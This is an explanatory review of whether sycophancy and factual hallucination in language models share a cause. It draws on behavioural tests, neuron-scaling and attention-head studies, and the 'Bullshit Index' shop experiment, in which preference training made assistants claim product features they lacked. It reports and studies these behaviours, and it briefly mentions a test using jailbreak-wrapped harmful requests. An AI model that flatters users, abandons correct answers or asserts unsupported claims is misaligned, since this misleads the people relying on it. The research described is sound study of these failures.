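# Are sycophancy and factual hallucination the same failure in language models?

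## What the two failures are, and what being the same would mean

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using patterns it learned from a vast body of writing. Developers usually then give it preference training, in which people or other models judge which of two answers is better and the model is pushed towards the preferred kind. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. They sometimes state falsehoods with full confidence, including through sycophancy, where the model goes along with a mistaken user, and hallucination, where it makes something up. Researchers disagree about whether these are two failures or one failure in two settings, and the answer bears on whether a single remedy could treat both.

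### One question asked three ways

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia without hinting at the answer. This is a neutral question, and a competent model answers Canberra. The user then asks again and adds, "I think it's Sydney." If the model changes its answer to Sydney, that is sycophancy, a shift towards what the user believes or wants without new evidence. Next, the user asks for the capital of Velmora, a country that does not exist. A model that replies "Port Elsin" has hallucinated, meaning it has confidently made a false or unsupported statement when it should have answered correctly or said it did not know. Saying "I don't know" or declining to answer is called abstention, and some form of it is the only good reply to the question about Velmora.

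The words "without new evidence" matter because a model that changes its answer after the user produces a good source has done nothing wrong. The neutral question matters even more, because only it can separate sycophancy from hallucination. Some models answer Sydney even when the user hasn't suggested it, which is a hallucination. When such a model gives the same answer to a user who believes in Sydney, its reply is word for word the one a sycophantic model gives, but its answer hasn't changed. The neutral question is therefore the baseline for the switch rate, the share of answers that change to the user's wrong answer once the user states it.

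The Velmora question is harder to classify than it looks because it contains a false premise (an untrue assumption). A model that answers as if the premise were true could count as agreeing with the user or as inventing facts.

### Agreement, opinion and praise

Researchers use "sycophancy" for more than giving way on facts. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and a model that replies that the user is brilliant and the answer is 5. Repeating the wrong answer is sycophantic agreement, which they distinguish from genuine agreement, where the user's claim is true. The compliment is sycophantic praise, and it would be just as excessive if the arithmetic were right. In a follow-up by the same group, *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), most of the sycophantic praise exaggerated the quality of the user's work,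 which a model can do without changing its position.

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) defines factual sycophancy as a shift from correcting a verifiably wrong claim to accepting it. It defines opinion sycophancy as a shift from a neutral stance to endorsing the user's view as the model's own. A model that drops its neutrality about a tax or a war has given way to the user, but it need not have said anything false. Factual sycophancy is therefore the form to compare with hallucination, and "sycophancy" here means that form unless qualified.

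In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and classified the behaviours in them by what the model defers to and how openly it does so. The target can be the user's position (a factual claim or an opinion) or the user as a person (traits or emotions). The model can defer openly or through framing, omission and tone. The counts below show how many papers cover each kind, and one paper can count more than once.

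| | Factual claims | Opinions | Personal traits | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

Research has concentrated on cases where a model contradicts a correct answer to match a user's error. Only one paper covers implicit deference to the user's traits, such as lowering standards for someone who seems less able.

Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Nearly all the experts (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they agreed much less on what it is. Averaged over the whole group, the ratings ranked the behaviours very reliably (0.96, where 1 is perfect). A single expert's ratings had a reliability of only 0.184, meaning that less than a fifth of the variation in individual ratings came from real differences between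 the behaviours. The behaviour with the highest average rating was the standard case, in which a model changes from a correct to an incorrect position after the user pushes back. On average, experts rated deference to a user's position as sycophantic whether it was open (1.13) or implicit (1.20). They rated deference to the person as sycophantic when it was open (1.15), but barely so when it was implicit (0.14).

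The sample leans towards people with a stake in how the term is defined: 47 of the 106 had written one of the reviewed papers, and 84% worked in academia. Even so, the disagreement has practical effects. Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini family ranked as the most sycophantic tested on SycEval, which measures whether a model yields to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures how much a model affirms users in open-ended advice. A claim that sycophancy does or does not share something with hallucination therefore means little until one knows which kind of sycophancy the researchers measured.

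### Contradiction and invention

It is also unclear exactly what counts as "hallucination". *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, divides it into two types. Intrinsic hallucination conflicts with the text that the user supplied, as when a summary contradicts the original. Extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the model's training data, and the supplied text neither supports nor refutes it. In the paper's example, a user asks about Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookstore in Hong Kong, and the model describes its unique collections of novels.

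Bang and colleagues also separate hallucination from plain factual error. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. By late 2024 that is false, but on their account it is not a hallucination, because it matches the training data. Another model is given a document stating that the 2024 games took place on Mars, and when asked where the document says they were held, it answers Paris. That is true, but it is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document. The broader definition given above, a confident false or unsupported statement, would include the Tokyo answer if the model should have flagged that its information might be out of date. Both definitions are acceptable, but the choice between them determines which errors a test counts as hallucinations, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with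 Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out.

If either kind of hallucination is closely related to sycophancy, extrinsic hallucination is the better candidate, and most of the debate concerns that kind. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tests intrinsic hallucination partly with passages that contradict what the model learned in training, and the correct response is to answer from the passage. A sycophancy test similarly puts a false claim in the prompt, but there the model fails if its answer follows the claim. A model that relied heavily on whatever the prompt contains would therefore do well on the *SteeringSafety* passages and badly with mistaken users.

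Bang and colleagues test for hallucination with two sets of questions. The first draws on Wikipedia, which they assume the model saw in training, so the model should answer. The second is about things that do not exist, so the model should abstain. They write new questions for each run, which makes it harder for a model to do well by having seen the test before.

### How much agreement overrides a right answer

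In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) define a model's sycophancy as the rate at which its replies endorse the stance in a user's message when that stance is false. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the best-known form of preference training.) They intend this to exclude competency failures, which are errors the model makes even when the user has expressed no stance. But the rate doesn't include replies to neutral questions, so a model that overrides a right answer can get the same score as one that never had a right answer.

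An invented example shows how much this can hide. A model is asked 1,000 neutral questions and gets 700 right and 200 wrong, and abstains on 100. A user then asks the same questions, each time stating a wrong answer that the model had not given.

| Reply to the neutral question | Questions | Then adopts the user's wrong answer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 | 140 | 20% |
| Wrong | 200 | 90 | 45% |
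| Abstains | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The overall rate of agreement with the wrong user is

0.7 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.29, or 29%.

That makes 290 cases, of which only 140 (48%) override a correct answer. In 90 cases the model replaces one wrong answer with another. In the other 60 it had no answer of its own and adopts the user's claim. A second invented model could answer 900 questions correctly and give way on 243 of those and on 47 of the remaining 100. Its total is also 290, but 84% of those cases override a correct answer. The two models get the same sycophancy score but probably need different fixes.

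Real models differ in this way too. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) asked three models multiple-choice questions in six languages, then challenged the answers with lines such as "Most people disagree with that answer. Are you sure?" They called changing a right answer "true sycophancy" and changing a wrong one "uninformed deference". On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in 65% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B in 50%. Each changed a right answer in about 23% of trials. Nearly all of the gap came from questions that Llama had answered wrongly at first.

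This design inflates uninformed deference because the challenges name no alternative answer and the formula counts any change. A wrong answer that becomes right after "Are you sure?" therefore counts as uninformed deference, just as a wrong answer that changes to another wrong answer does.

A single correct neutral answer may also be a lucky guess. Suppose the 1,000 invented questions each have four options, and all 200 wrong answers came from blind guessing. Blind guesses fail three times in four, so the model made about 267 of them, and about 67 were right. If it abandons those 67 answers to agree with the user at the same 45% rate as the wrong ones, about 30 of the 140 apparent overrides did not override any knowledge. The share of agreement that overrides knowledge then falls from 48% to 38%. The correction grows as accuracy drops. Llama got about half of its questions right on the other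 test that Pokharel and Agrawal used, and on the same assumption a third of those right answers would be luck. Blind guessing is an extreme assumption, since many errors are firm misconceptions, but Pokharel and Agrawal cannot rule it out because they judge competence from a single neutral answer.

Vennemeyer and colleagues guard against lucky answers by sampling 50 answers to each neutral question. They keep the question only if at least 80% of the answers are right and the model gives the right answer about 2.7 times the probability of its nearest rival. This filter discards the invented model's 90 and 60 cases before the study starts, so whatever such a study finds inside the model is about overrides, and the study cannot show how often agreement is an override.

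### Looking inside a model

Some of the evidence on whether the two failures are the same comes from inside the model. A model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list through a stack of layers that adjust it. A neuron is a unit in a layer that computes one number from the numbers it receives. An attention head is a larger component that moves information from earlier pieces of the text to the piece the model is processing.

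A list of several thousand numbers can also be treated as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some property varies, such as whether a statement is false. Researchers usually find a direction by averaging the activations over examples that have the property and subtracting the average over examples that lack it. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property from the activations. Steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining, by adding, removing or scaling activations while the model runs. Ablation switches off a component or a direction to see what behaviour depends on it.

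A successful probe shows that a model contains some information, even if the model doesn't use it, while an ablation tests whether removing a component changes the model's behaviour. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) could read signs of sycophancy from several kinds of component, but steering worked best in a small subset of attention heads in the middle layers. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), switching off two heads that seemed likely to specialise in particular modes of sycophancy had almost no effect.

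The tools work best together. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) combined them in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They took questions that a model answered correctly when asked neutrally but wrongly once the user had named a wrong option. They then copied activations from the neutral run into the run with the user's opinion, one layer at a time, to find where the right answer came back. In Llama 3.1 8B, the user's opinion began to have an effect around layer 12, but the model settled on an answer only from layer 17 onwards. Probes on the important early attention heads could recover the user's wrong answer but could not reliably recover the right one. Ablating a small set of these heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely lowered accuracy on neutral questions. The later heads carried whichever answer the model was about to give.

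Two behaviors can share a head and still differ, since one head can produce different outputs at different times. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked heads by how much their output changed in three tasks: agreeing with a false claim, judging whether statements are true, and agreeing with an opinion on a contested matter. In five models, the top heads for the three tasks overlapped far more than expected by chance. Pandey then compared the directions using the cosine, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Across models, the directions for false agreement and for false statements scored between 0.43 and 0.81, while the opinion direction scored below 0.14 against the factual one. Opinion agreement thus uses many of the same heads, but their output for it is nearly unrelated. When Pandey switched the heads off, the rate of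 opinion agreement changed only a little, and not consistently up or down.

### Four senses of "the same failure"

With these pieces in place, the claim that sycophancy and hallucination are "the same failure" can mean at least four things.

Calling the two failures the same can mean that their outward behaviour is the same. This is loosely true, because both give the user a confident falsehood, and that may be enough for someone who only needs to know whether to trust a reply. But outward behaviour is little guide to what produced the reply. For example, genuine and sycophantic agreement both repeat the user's answer, yet Vennemeyer and colleagues could tell them apart inside the model.

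Being the same can also mean having the same cause in training. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception in language models, traces fabricated citations to training that rewarded fluent, citation-shaped text, and sycophancy to training that reinforced agreement-shaped text. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues that hallucination is "formally isomorphic" to sycophancy because in both, the model pursues a stand-in for the real goal that it cannot distinguish from the goal itself. But the stand-in is agreement in sycophancy and fluency or confidence in hallucination, so the argument shows only that the two failures have the same form, which many other training failures share. A stronger claim of common cause would require a single feature of training whose removal reduced both. Even then, the two failures could depend on different parts of the model, since a single training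 pressure can shape many separate parts.

The claim can also mean that the two failures share internal parts, to varying degrees. They might share attention heads, both heads and directions, or only machinery that every answer needs. The late heads that Chen and colleagues found would be active in sycophancy, in hallucination and in a correct reply about Canberra, so finding them in both failures would not show that the failures are the same. Baez and colleagues borrow a stricter test from cognitive science, double dissociation, which counts two processes as distinct when each can be impaired while the other stays intact. They applied it to factual and opinion sycophancy and got different results in two models, so whether two failures are the same in this sense may depend on the model.

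Finally, the claim can mean that whatever reduces one failure also reduces the other. This sense matters most to developers, who can test it without settling the others. But a shared treatment is poor evidence that the failures are the same in any other sense, because steering one behaviour can change others. Siu and colleagues call this entanglement. They found that steering against hallucination also moved models' political views, from 25% to the right to 28% to the left depending on the model. This doesn't show that hallucination and political leaning are one failure, so a similar effect on sycophancy wouldn't be enough to show that sycophancy and hallucination are.

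## The view that both come from complying too readily

On one view, a model gives people what they want at the expense of truth both when it hallucinates and when it is sycophantic. A user who asks for the capital of Velmora wants an answer, so the model names one. A user who says they believe the capital is Sydney usually wants agreement, so the model switches its answer to Sydney.

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives this view its most testable form. It calls the shared tendency over-compliance, meaning satisfying a request at the cost of truth, safety or integrity, and compares it to people lying to make a good impression. Other researchers say models hallucinate because training rewards guessing. The paper treats such guessing as one symptom of over-compliance, and helping with a dangerous request as another.

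If this view is right, whatever causes hallucination inside a model should also make the model defer to users. To test this, researchers looked for neurons whose activity correlates with hallucination, raised and lowered that activity, and measured behaviour that has little to do with recalling facts.

### Finding the neurons

Gao and colleagues began with TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge quiz questions. They had a model answer each question ten times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary, and kept only the questions it got right all ten times or wrong all ten times. They excluded from the wrong group any question on which the model said "I don't know". This gave them 1,000 consistently right cases and 1,000 consistently wrong ones. The ten wrong answers to a question did not have to match, so the wrong group may include both firm misconceptions and answers that the model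 made up anew each time.

They then used another model, GPT-4o, to mark the words that carried the answer. In "The capital is Canberra", only "Canberra" counts. For those words they measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer. The neurons in question sit in the feed-forward part of the layer, which is separate from the attention heads. Each one adds a small vector (a list of numbers) to the layer's output, and its contribution is

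length of the neuron's own vector ÷ length of the layer's whole output vector.

A neuron that adds a vector of length 0.2 to an output of length 10 has a contribution of 0.02. Gao and colleagues averaged this contribution separately over the answer words and over all the other words in the response.

These averages went into a classifier that multiplies each neuron's contribution by a weight and converts the sum into a probability of hallucination. Training penalizes the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The neurons that keep a positive weight are the H-Neurons, and the more they contribute, the more likely the answer is to be wrong.

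To train such a classifier, Gao and colleagues say they label only the answer words of wrong responses as "hallucination". The answer words of right responses and the filler words in both kinds of response are negative examples, so that the classifier does not pick neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact or writes a sentence. The paper's equation instead treats right answers as the positive class. This is presumably a mistake, because a classifier trained that way would find neurons associated with correct answers.

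The table shows how often the classifiers correctly distinguished hallucinated responses from faithful ones. The figures in brackets are for classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The test sets were balanced, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | TriviaQA | Web questions | Biomedical questions | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
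| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The classifiers were trained only on trivia, but they also work on biomedical questions. They use very few neurons, roughly 160 in Mistral 7B and about nine in Llama 3.1 8B, out of some 460,000 in each. The last column, which is closest to the Velmora question, has the least consistent results. In Llama 3.1 8B, the H-Neurons did worse than chance at detecting invented answers. In Mistral 7B, random neurons already scored 80.9%, so much of the signal was available almost anywhere in the model. The other four models support the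 claim well.

### Turning them up and down

Gao and colleagues tested what the neurons do by multiplying their activity by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model ran. A factor of 0 switches the neurons off, and a factor of 1 leaves them unchanged. Tripling a neuron's activity roughly triples its contribution to the layer's output, because one neuron makes up so little of that output.

They tracked a "compliance rate" on four tests. FalseQA consists of questions with false premises, such as one about a cat's feathers, and a model complies if it answers without correcting the premise. In FaithEval, the prompt contains a passage with made-up facts, and a model complies if it answers from the passage (which FaithEval scores as correct). In the sycophancy test, the user responds to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the rate is the share of initially right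 answers that the model changes to wrong ones. The last test uses 390 harmful requests, each inside a prompt designed to get past the model's safety training, and the rate is how often the model helps.

Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor on all four tests. The average slope was about 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of scaling, compliance rose by about nine points in the smaller models and seven in the larger ones between switching the neurons off and tripling them. The rise was not always steady. Certain models became less compliant at intermediate factors on FalseQA and the harmful requests, and Gemma 3 4B became more compliant and then less so on the sycophancy test. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification may push a model's activations outside their usual range.

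The sycophancy test is fairly strict in that it counts only right answers that become wrong. It leaves out cases where the model's first answer was wrong, which made up much of the deference that Pokharel and Agrawal measured. But the user in this test never proposes an answer, so a model that changes its answer from Canberra to Melbourne when the user pushes back has given in to doubt, which is not quite the same as adopting the user's belief.

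Gao and colleagues also asked whether the neurons appear when a model first learns to predict text, which produces a base model, or during instruction tuning, which turns the base model into an assistant. They applied the classifiers they had trained on the assistants, unchanged, to the base models and measured AUROC, the chance that a classifier rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one (0.5 is guesswork). The classifiers scored clearly above 0.5 on all six base models, and above 0.86 on TriviaQA for the two Mistral models. Instruction tuning also changed the H-Neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons. In a ranking from 0 (most changed) to 1 (least changed), the H-Neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral Small and more than 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models.

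So the link between these neurons and wrong answers exists before a model is trained as an assistant. But Gao and colleagues did not report scaling the neurons in base models, so their evidence that the neurons affect compliance comes only from the finished assistants. It is also unclear what over-compliance would mean in a base model, which continues text and has no user to satisfy. They argue that training to predict text rewards fluent continuations whether or not they are true, so a model learns early to fill in what it doesn't know.

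### Other explanations for the scaling result

The random neurons in the table served as a control only for detection. Gao and colleagues report no control for the scaling experiment. One would have been useful, because tripling the activations of any set of neurons might disturb a model, and a disturbed model could easily abandon correct answers under pushback or lose some of its safety training.

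Two points count against this explanation. Disturbing the neurons should do damage whether they are turned up or down, but turning them down generally made models less compliant. Complying on FaithEval also requires a model to read a passage and choose the matching option, which a damaged model would do worse. So the H-Neurons probably do push models towards compliance, though without a control it is hard to tell how much of the slope is specific to them.

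A second explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that the neurons may respond to material that is unfamiliar to the model. Gao and colleagues excluded refusals from the training set, so the classifier compared responses to questions the model could answer with responses to questions it couldn't, and never compared complying with declining. If the neurons do track unfamiliarity, amplifying them would make the model treat familiar material as unfamiliar. It might well then rely on the passage in the prompt, accept the user's premise and back down when challenged, even without a tendency to please. Over-compliance better explains help with harmful requests, but that is also one of the tests on which some of the curves wavered.

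Invented entities could help distinguish the two explanations. If the neurons cause over-compliance, switching them off should make a model answer "I don't know" more often when asked about Velmora, an invented country. If they signal unfamiliarity, switching them off should make the model treat Velmora as familiar and invent a capital more often. Gao and colleagues used invented entities only to test detection.

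### The effect on ordinary hallucination

If one set of neurons drives both failures, changing those neurons should also change how often a model hallucinates. Gao and colleagues don't report whether it does for ordinary questions. They measured TriviaQA performance with the neurons switched off, but only to set the strength of the classifier's penalty, choosing the setting that best combined detection accuracy with remaining TriviaQA performance. They also concede that simply turning the neurons up or down is not enough to control hallucination.

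Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, ran the missing experiment, with random neurons as a control. They selected H-Neurons separately for six kinds of task, then scaled the neurons' activations in three models on 200 new questions per task. Switching the neurons off raised the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling their activations lowered it by 0.06. Neither change was statistically significant, and scaling random neurons had almost no effect either. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that the neurons are markers of hallucination but can't be used to control it.

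Their definition of hallucination is very broad, though. Besides TriviaQA and school science, the tasks included judging the tone of financial news, identifying legal holdings, making moral judgements and spotting vulnerable code, and any wrong answer counted as a hallucination. A model that misjudges the tone of a sentence has made a mistake, but it hasn't invented anything. This breadth probably explains part of their other main finding, that classifiers trained on one kind of task did poorly on the rest. The average AUROC fell from 0.783 to 0.563, and in one model a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, far below the 0.5 expected from chance.

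Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, stayed closer to factual knowledge by using medical questions. They intervened on selected neurons in four models, using four sets of questions, which gave 16 comparisons with control interventions. None was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Stronger interventions did not help. A few comparisons had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers. The interventions also changed only one layer at a time, so a broader intervention might still succeed.

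Both groups point out that the causal result in *H-Neurons* was about over-compliance, not factual errors. The H-Neurons predict hallucination and influence compliance, but that does not make them a cause of both. A neuron's activity can reflect an answer's unreliability without causing it, and still affect how the model responds to a user who disagrees.

### Whether these particular neurons matter

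Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search for H-Neurons in Google's Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant MedGemma 4B. Detection replicated in both models and on all three question sets, with AUROC between 0.61 and 0.97. They then scaled the neurons and measured the percentage of right answers on 500 questions, repeating each run five times.

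| Model and questions | Unchanged | Switched off | Doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

Switching the H-Neurons off lowered accuracy significantly in both models, and Cavus and colleagues take this as confirmation that the neurons, as a group, affect what a model does. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because their significance test compared the switched-off model with the unchanged one, not with a model that had random neurons switched off. In Gemma, switching off random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the H-Neurons. In MedGemma, it raised accuracy by 1.8 points, a change twice as large as the drop from switching off the H-Neurons.

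The drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret. A model with less over-compliance should abstain more, but Cavus and colleagues scored an explicit refusal as incorrect, so the lost correct answers may have been replaced by invented ones or by "I don't know". They ran no sycophancy test, and they note that they did not check whether the intervention damaged the model's general abilities.

When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, a classifier with this kind of penalty tends to keep one more or less arbitrarily and give the others a weight of zero. The clearest result from Cavus and colleagues is good evidence that this happened with the H-Neurons. Of 22 H-Neurons selected in Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron that the classifier had left out. When they repeated the selection on resampled data, two selections shared on average 45% to 69% of the neurons that appeared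 in either. When they used a penalty that spreads weight across similar neurons, at most a quarter of the H-Neurons were still among the top-ranked neurons.

The choice of neurons also depended on the questions. The trivia and biomedical sets had four H-Neurons in common, far more than expected by chance, but no neuron appeared for all three question sets. The classifier trained on trivia still scored 0.868 on biomedical questions, so factual errors in different fields seem to produce a similar signal that can be detected from many different neurons. This transfer between fields is better evidence about factual hallucination than the weak transfer that Vaddi and Vaddi found between tasks as different as moral judgement and code.

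Vankadaru and colleagues found the same redundancy by varying the number of neurons. Carefully selected neurons beat random ones only in small sets, mainly those with fewer than about 50, and the two did equally well by about 300. Gao and colleagues found that nine selected neurons beat nine random ones in Llama 3.1 8B, but selection helps most in sets that small. Their result shows that some neurons are better indicators than others, but not that only a few carry the information.

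None of this refutes the over-compliance view, since many neurons could carry the same tendency. Redundancy could explain why switching off a handful of neurons hardly changes the hallucination rate, because the others would still produce hallucinations. It explains less well why tripling them also had no effect. Redundancy also weakens the most striking part of the original claim, that researchers had found a tiny group of neurons involved in both failures.

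### The missing reverse test

If a single tendency lies behind both failures, finding the neurons associated with sycophancy and turning them down should also make the model invent fewer answers to neutral questions. None of the neuron studies described here tested this.

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, came closest. They identified the roughly 3% of feed-forward neurons that best predicted sycophancy in two Gemma 2 models and retrained only those, using examples in which the assistant does not give way. They then measured how often each model preferred a sycophantic reply to a neutral one. On philosophy questions, the rate fell from 90% to 50% in the smaller model and from 99% to 61% in the larger. On political questions, it rose from 50% to 80% in the smaller model and from 74% to 86% in the larger. All of their benchmarks measured sycophancy, so the results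 don't show whether the retraining affected hallucination. The political results also make it doubtful that these neurons carry a general tendency to comply, because losing such a tendency should have made the models defer less on every subject.

The sycophancy evidence also points to other parts of the model. H-Neurons are all feed-forward neurons, whereas Genadi and colleagues found sycophancy easiest to steer through attention heads. These findings are compatible because heads and feed-forward neurons pass information to each other, but they give little reason to assume that someone looking for the components behind sycophancy would find the H-Neurons.

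### Indifference to truth

A philosophical version of the view attributes both failures to indifference to truth rather than to compliance. In his essay *On Bullshit* (1986), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean speech produced without caring whether it is true. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models and counts both failures as bullshit, hallucination because it consists of unverified claims and sycophancy because it is insincere agreement or flattery.

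To measure indifference, they compare what a model claims with what it seems to believe. They put a statement to the model as a multiple-choice question and read off the probability, p, that it gives to the statement being true. Then they record whether the model asserts the statement in its actual reply (y = 1) or denies it (y = 0). Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between p and y over many statements. An index near 0 means that the model's claims follow its beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means that they have little to do with them.

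Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it asserts the first and third and denies the others, r drops to 0.14 and the index rises to 0.86. If it denies the first two and asserts the last two, r is −0.99 and the index is again 0.01. That low index fits Frankfurt's idea, because a consistent liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it.

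Liang and colleagues tested the index in a simulated shop where an assistant advises customers. Each customer wants a particular feature, and the assistant's information shows that the cheapest product has it, shows that it doesn't, or leaves the matter open. They compared models before and after preference training that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. In Llama 3 8B, the share of replies claiming that the product had the feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the product lacked it, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when the assistant had no information. The index rose by 0.285. The models' beliefs, as measured by the multiple-choice questions, did not worsen as much, so the training seems mainly to have made the models' claims depend less on their beliefs.

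The shop experiment is better evidence for a common cause than anything in the neuron studies. When the assistant claims a feature that it can see is missing, it contradicts the information it has, which resembles sycophancy. When it claims a feature that it has no information about, that resembles hallucination. The same kind of training greatly increased both. But in both cases the customer hopes to hear yes, whereas someone who asks for the capital of Velmora has no reason to prefer "Port Elsin" to any other name. The view explains that case only if models learn to give users any answer at all, not just the answer they want, and the shop experiment does not test this.

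The main objection to the bullshit account comes from the index. Liang and colleagues accept that some hallucinations are honest mistakes, in which a model asserts something false that it also rates as probably true. Because these claims follow the model's beliefs, they would score low on the index. A model that has learned a popular misconception and repeats it is hallucinating, but not bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense. The questions that Gao and colleagues' models got wrong ten times out of ten may include many such cases.

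A more basic objection is that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense. Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu hold this view, so although they also say that chatbots bullshit, they attribute the bullshit to the designers' intentions. Liang and colleagues reply that it is enough to look at how a model represents the world and which outcomes it favours, which they call its effective belief and effective intent. This makes indifference to truth measurable, but it leaves open whether a probability on a multiple-choice option counts as a belief.

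The category is also very broad, including empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true). When Liang and colleagues asked people to identify these forms in models' replies, agreement between raters was between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sycophancy and hallucination could both belong to such a broad category and still have no more in common with each other than with anything else in it.

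## The view that one overrides knowledge and the other fills a gap

The rival view is that sycophancy overrides a model's knowledge, while hallucination fills a gap in it. A model that switches from Canberra to Sydney had a right answer to give, whereas one that names a capital for Velmora did not.

If sycophancy overrides knowledge and hallucination fills a gap, a model that agrees with a mistaken user should still contain the right answer, or at least some sign that the user is wrong. A model that invents the name of a capital city should contain neither the right name nor any sign that the invented one is wrong, and the fault should lie in whatever part of the model determines whether it answers. Most of the relevant experiments concern sycophancy.

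### Where the user's opinion takes over

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven small models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects. They added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" to each question, naming one of the three wrong options at random. The models picked that option 63.7% of the time on average. This figure includes questions that a model would have got wrong anyway, but a model that ignored the opinion would have picked the user's option at most a third of the time.

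To find where the shift happens, they used the logit lens, a technique that takes the activations at an intermediate layer and computes what the model would answer if it stopped there. This gives each option a raw score at every layer, which they rescaled so that layers could be compared:

decision score = (option's raw score − lowest raw score) ÷ (highest raw score − lowest raw score)

If the four options have raw scores of 1, 2, 3 and 5, the last has a decision score of 1 and the third has 0.5.

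In Llama 3.1 8B, the right answer and the user's answer scored about equally through the first ten layers, with or without an opinion in the prompt. The two runs diverged between layers 16 and 19, with the right answer scoring higher when the prompt had no opinion and the user's answer scoring higher when it did. Wang and colleagues then copied activations between the runs at layer 32. Copying from the run without an opinion reduced sycophancy by 36%, and copying in the other direction raised it to 47%. They take this as proof that late activations cause sycophancy. But Llama 3.1 8B has only 32 layers, so copying activations at that point is close to copying the answer itself.

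When the user had given an opinion, the decision scores showed no strong preference for the right answer at any layer. Wang and colleagues themselves write that the opinion prevents such a preference from emerging. The scores therefore don't support the word "override", which suggests that the model first settles on Canberra and then discards it.

Later experiments by Chen and colleagues support the same conclusion. They had found that the opinion takes effect around layer 12 in this model, well before the model settles on an answer. To separate the two steps, they swapped the letters of two options in a control prompt with no opinion, so the model had to change its letter to stay right. The late heads mattered both for this harmless change and for sycophancy, but the early heads mattered only when there was an opinion. So the opinion seems to redirect the model's search for an answer before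 it finds one. The model knows the capital in the sense that it can answer a neutral question, but it may never retrieve "Canberra" in the conversation where it says "Sydney".

When the user expressed doubt without suggesting an answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"), only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as before. Several of the heads specific to this case carried the model's original, correct answer after the user objected, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it. This is much closer to a literal override, because the correct answer is present and the model moves away from it.

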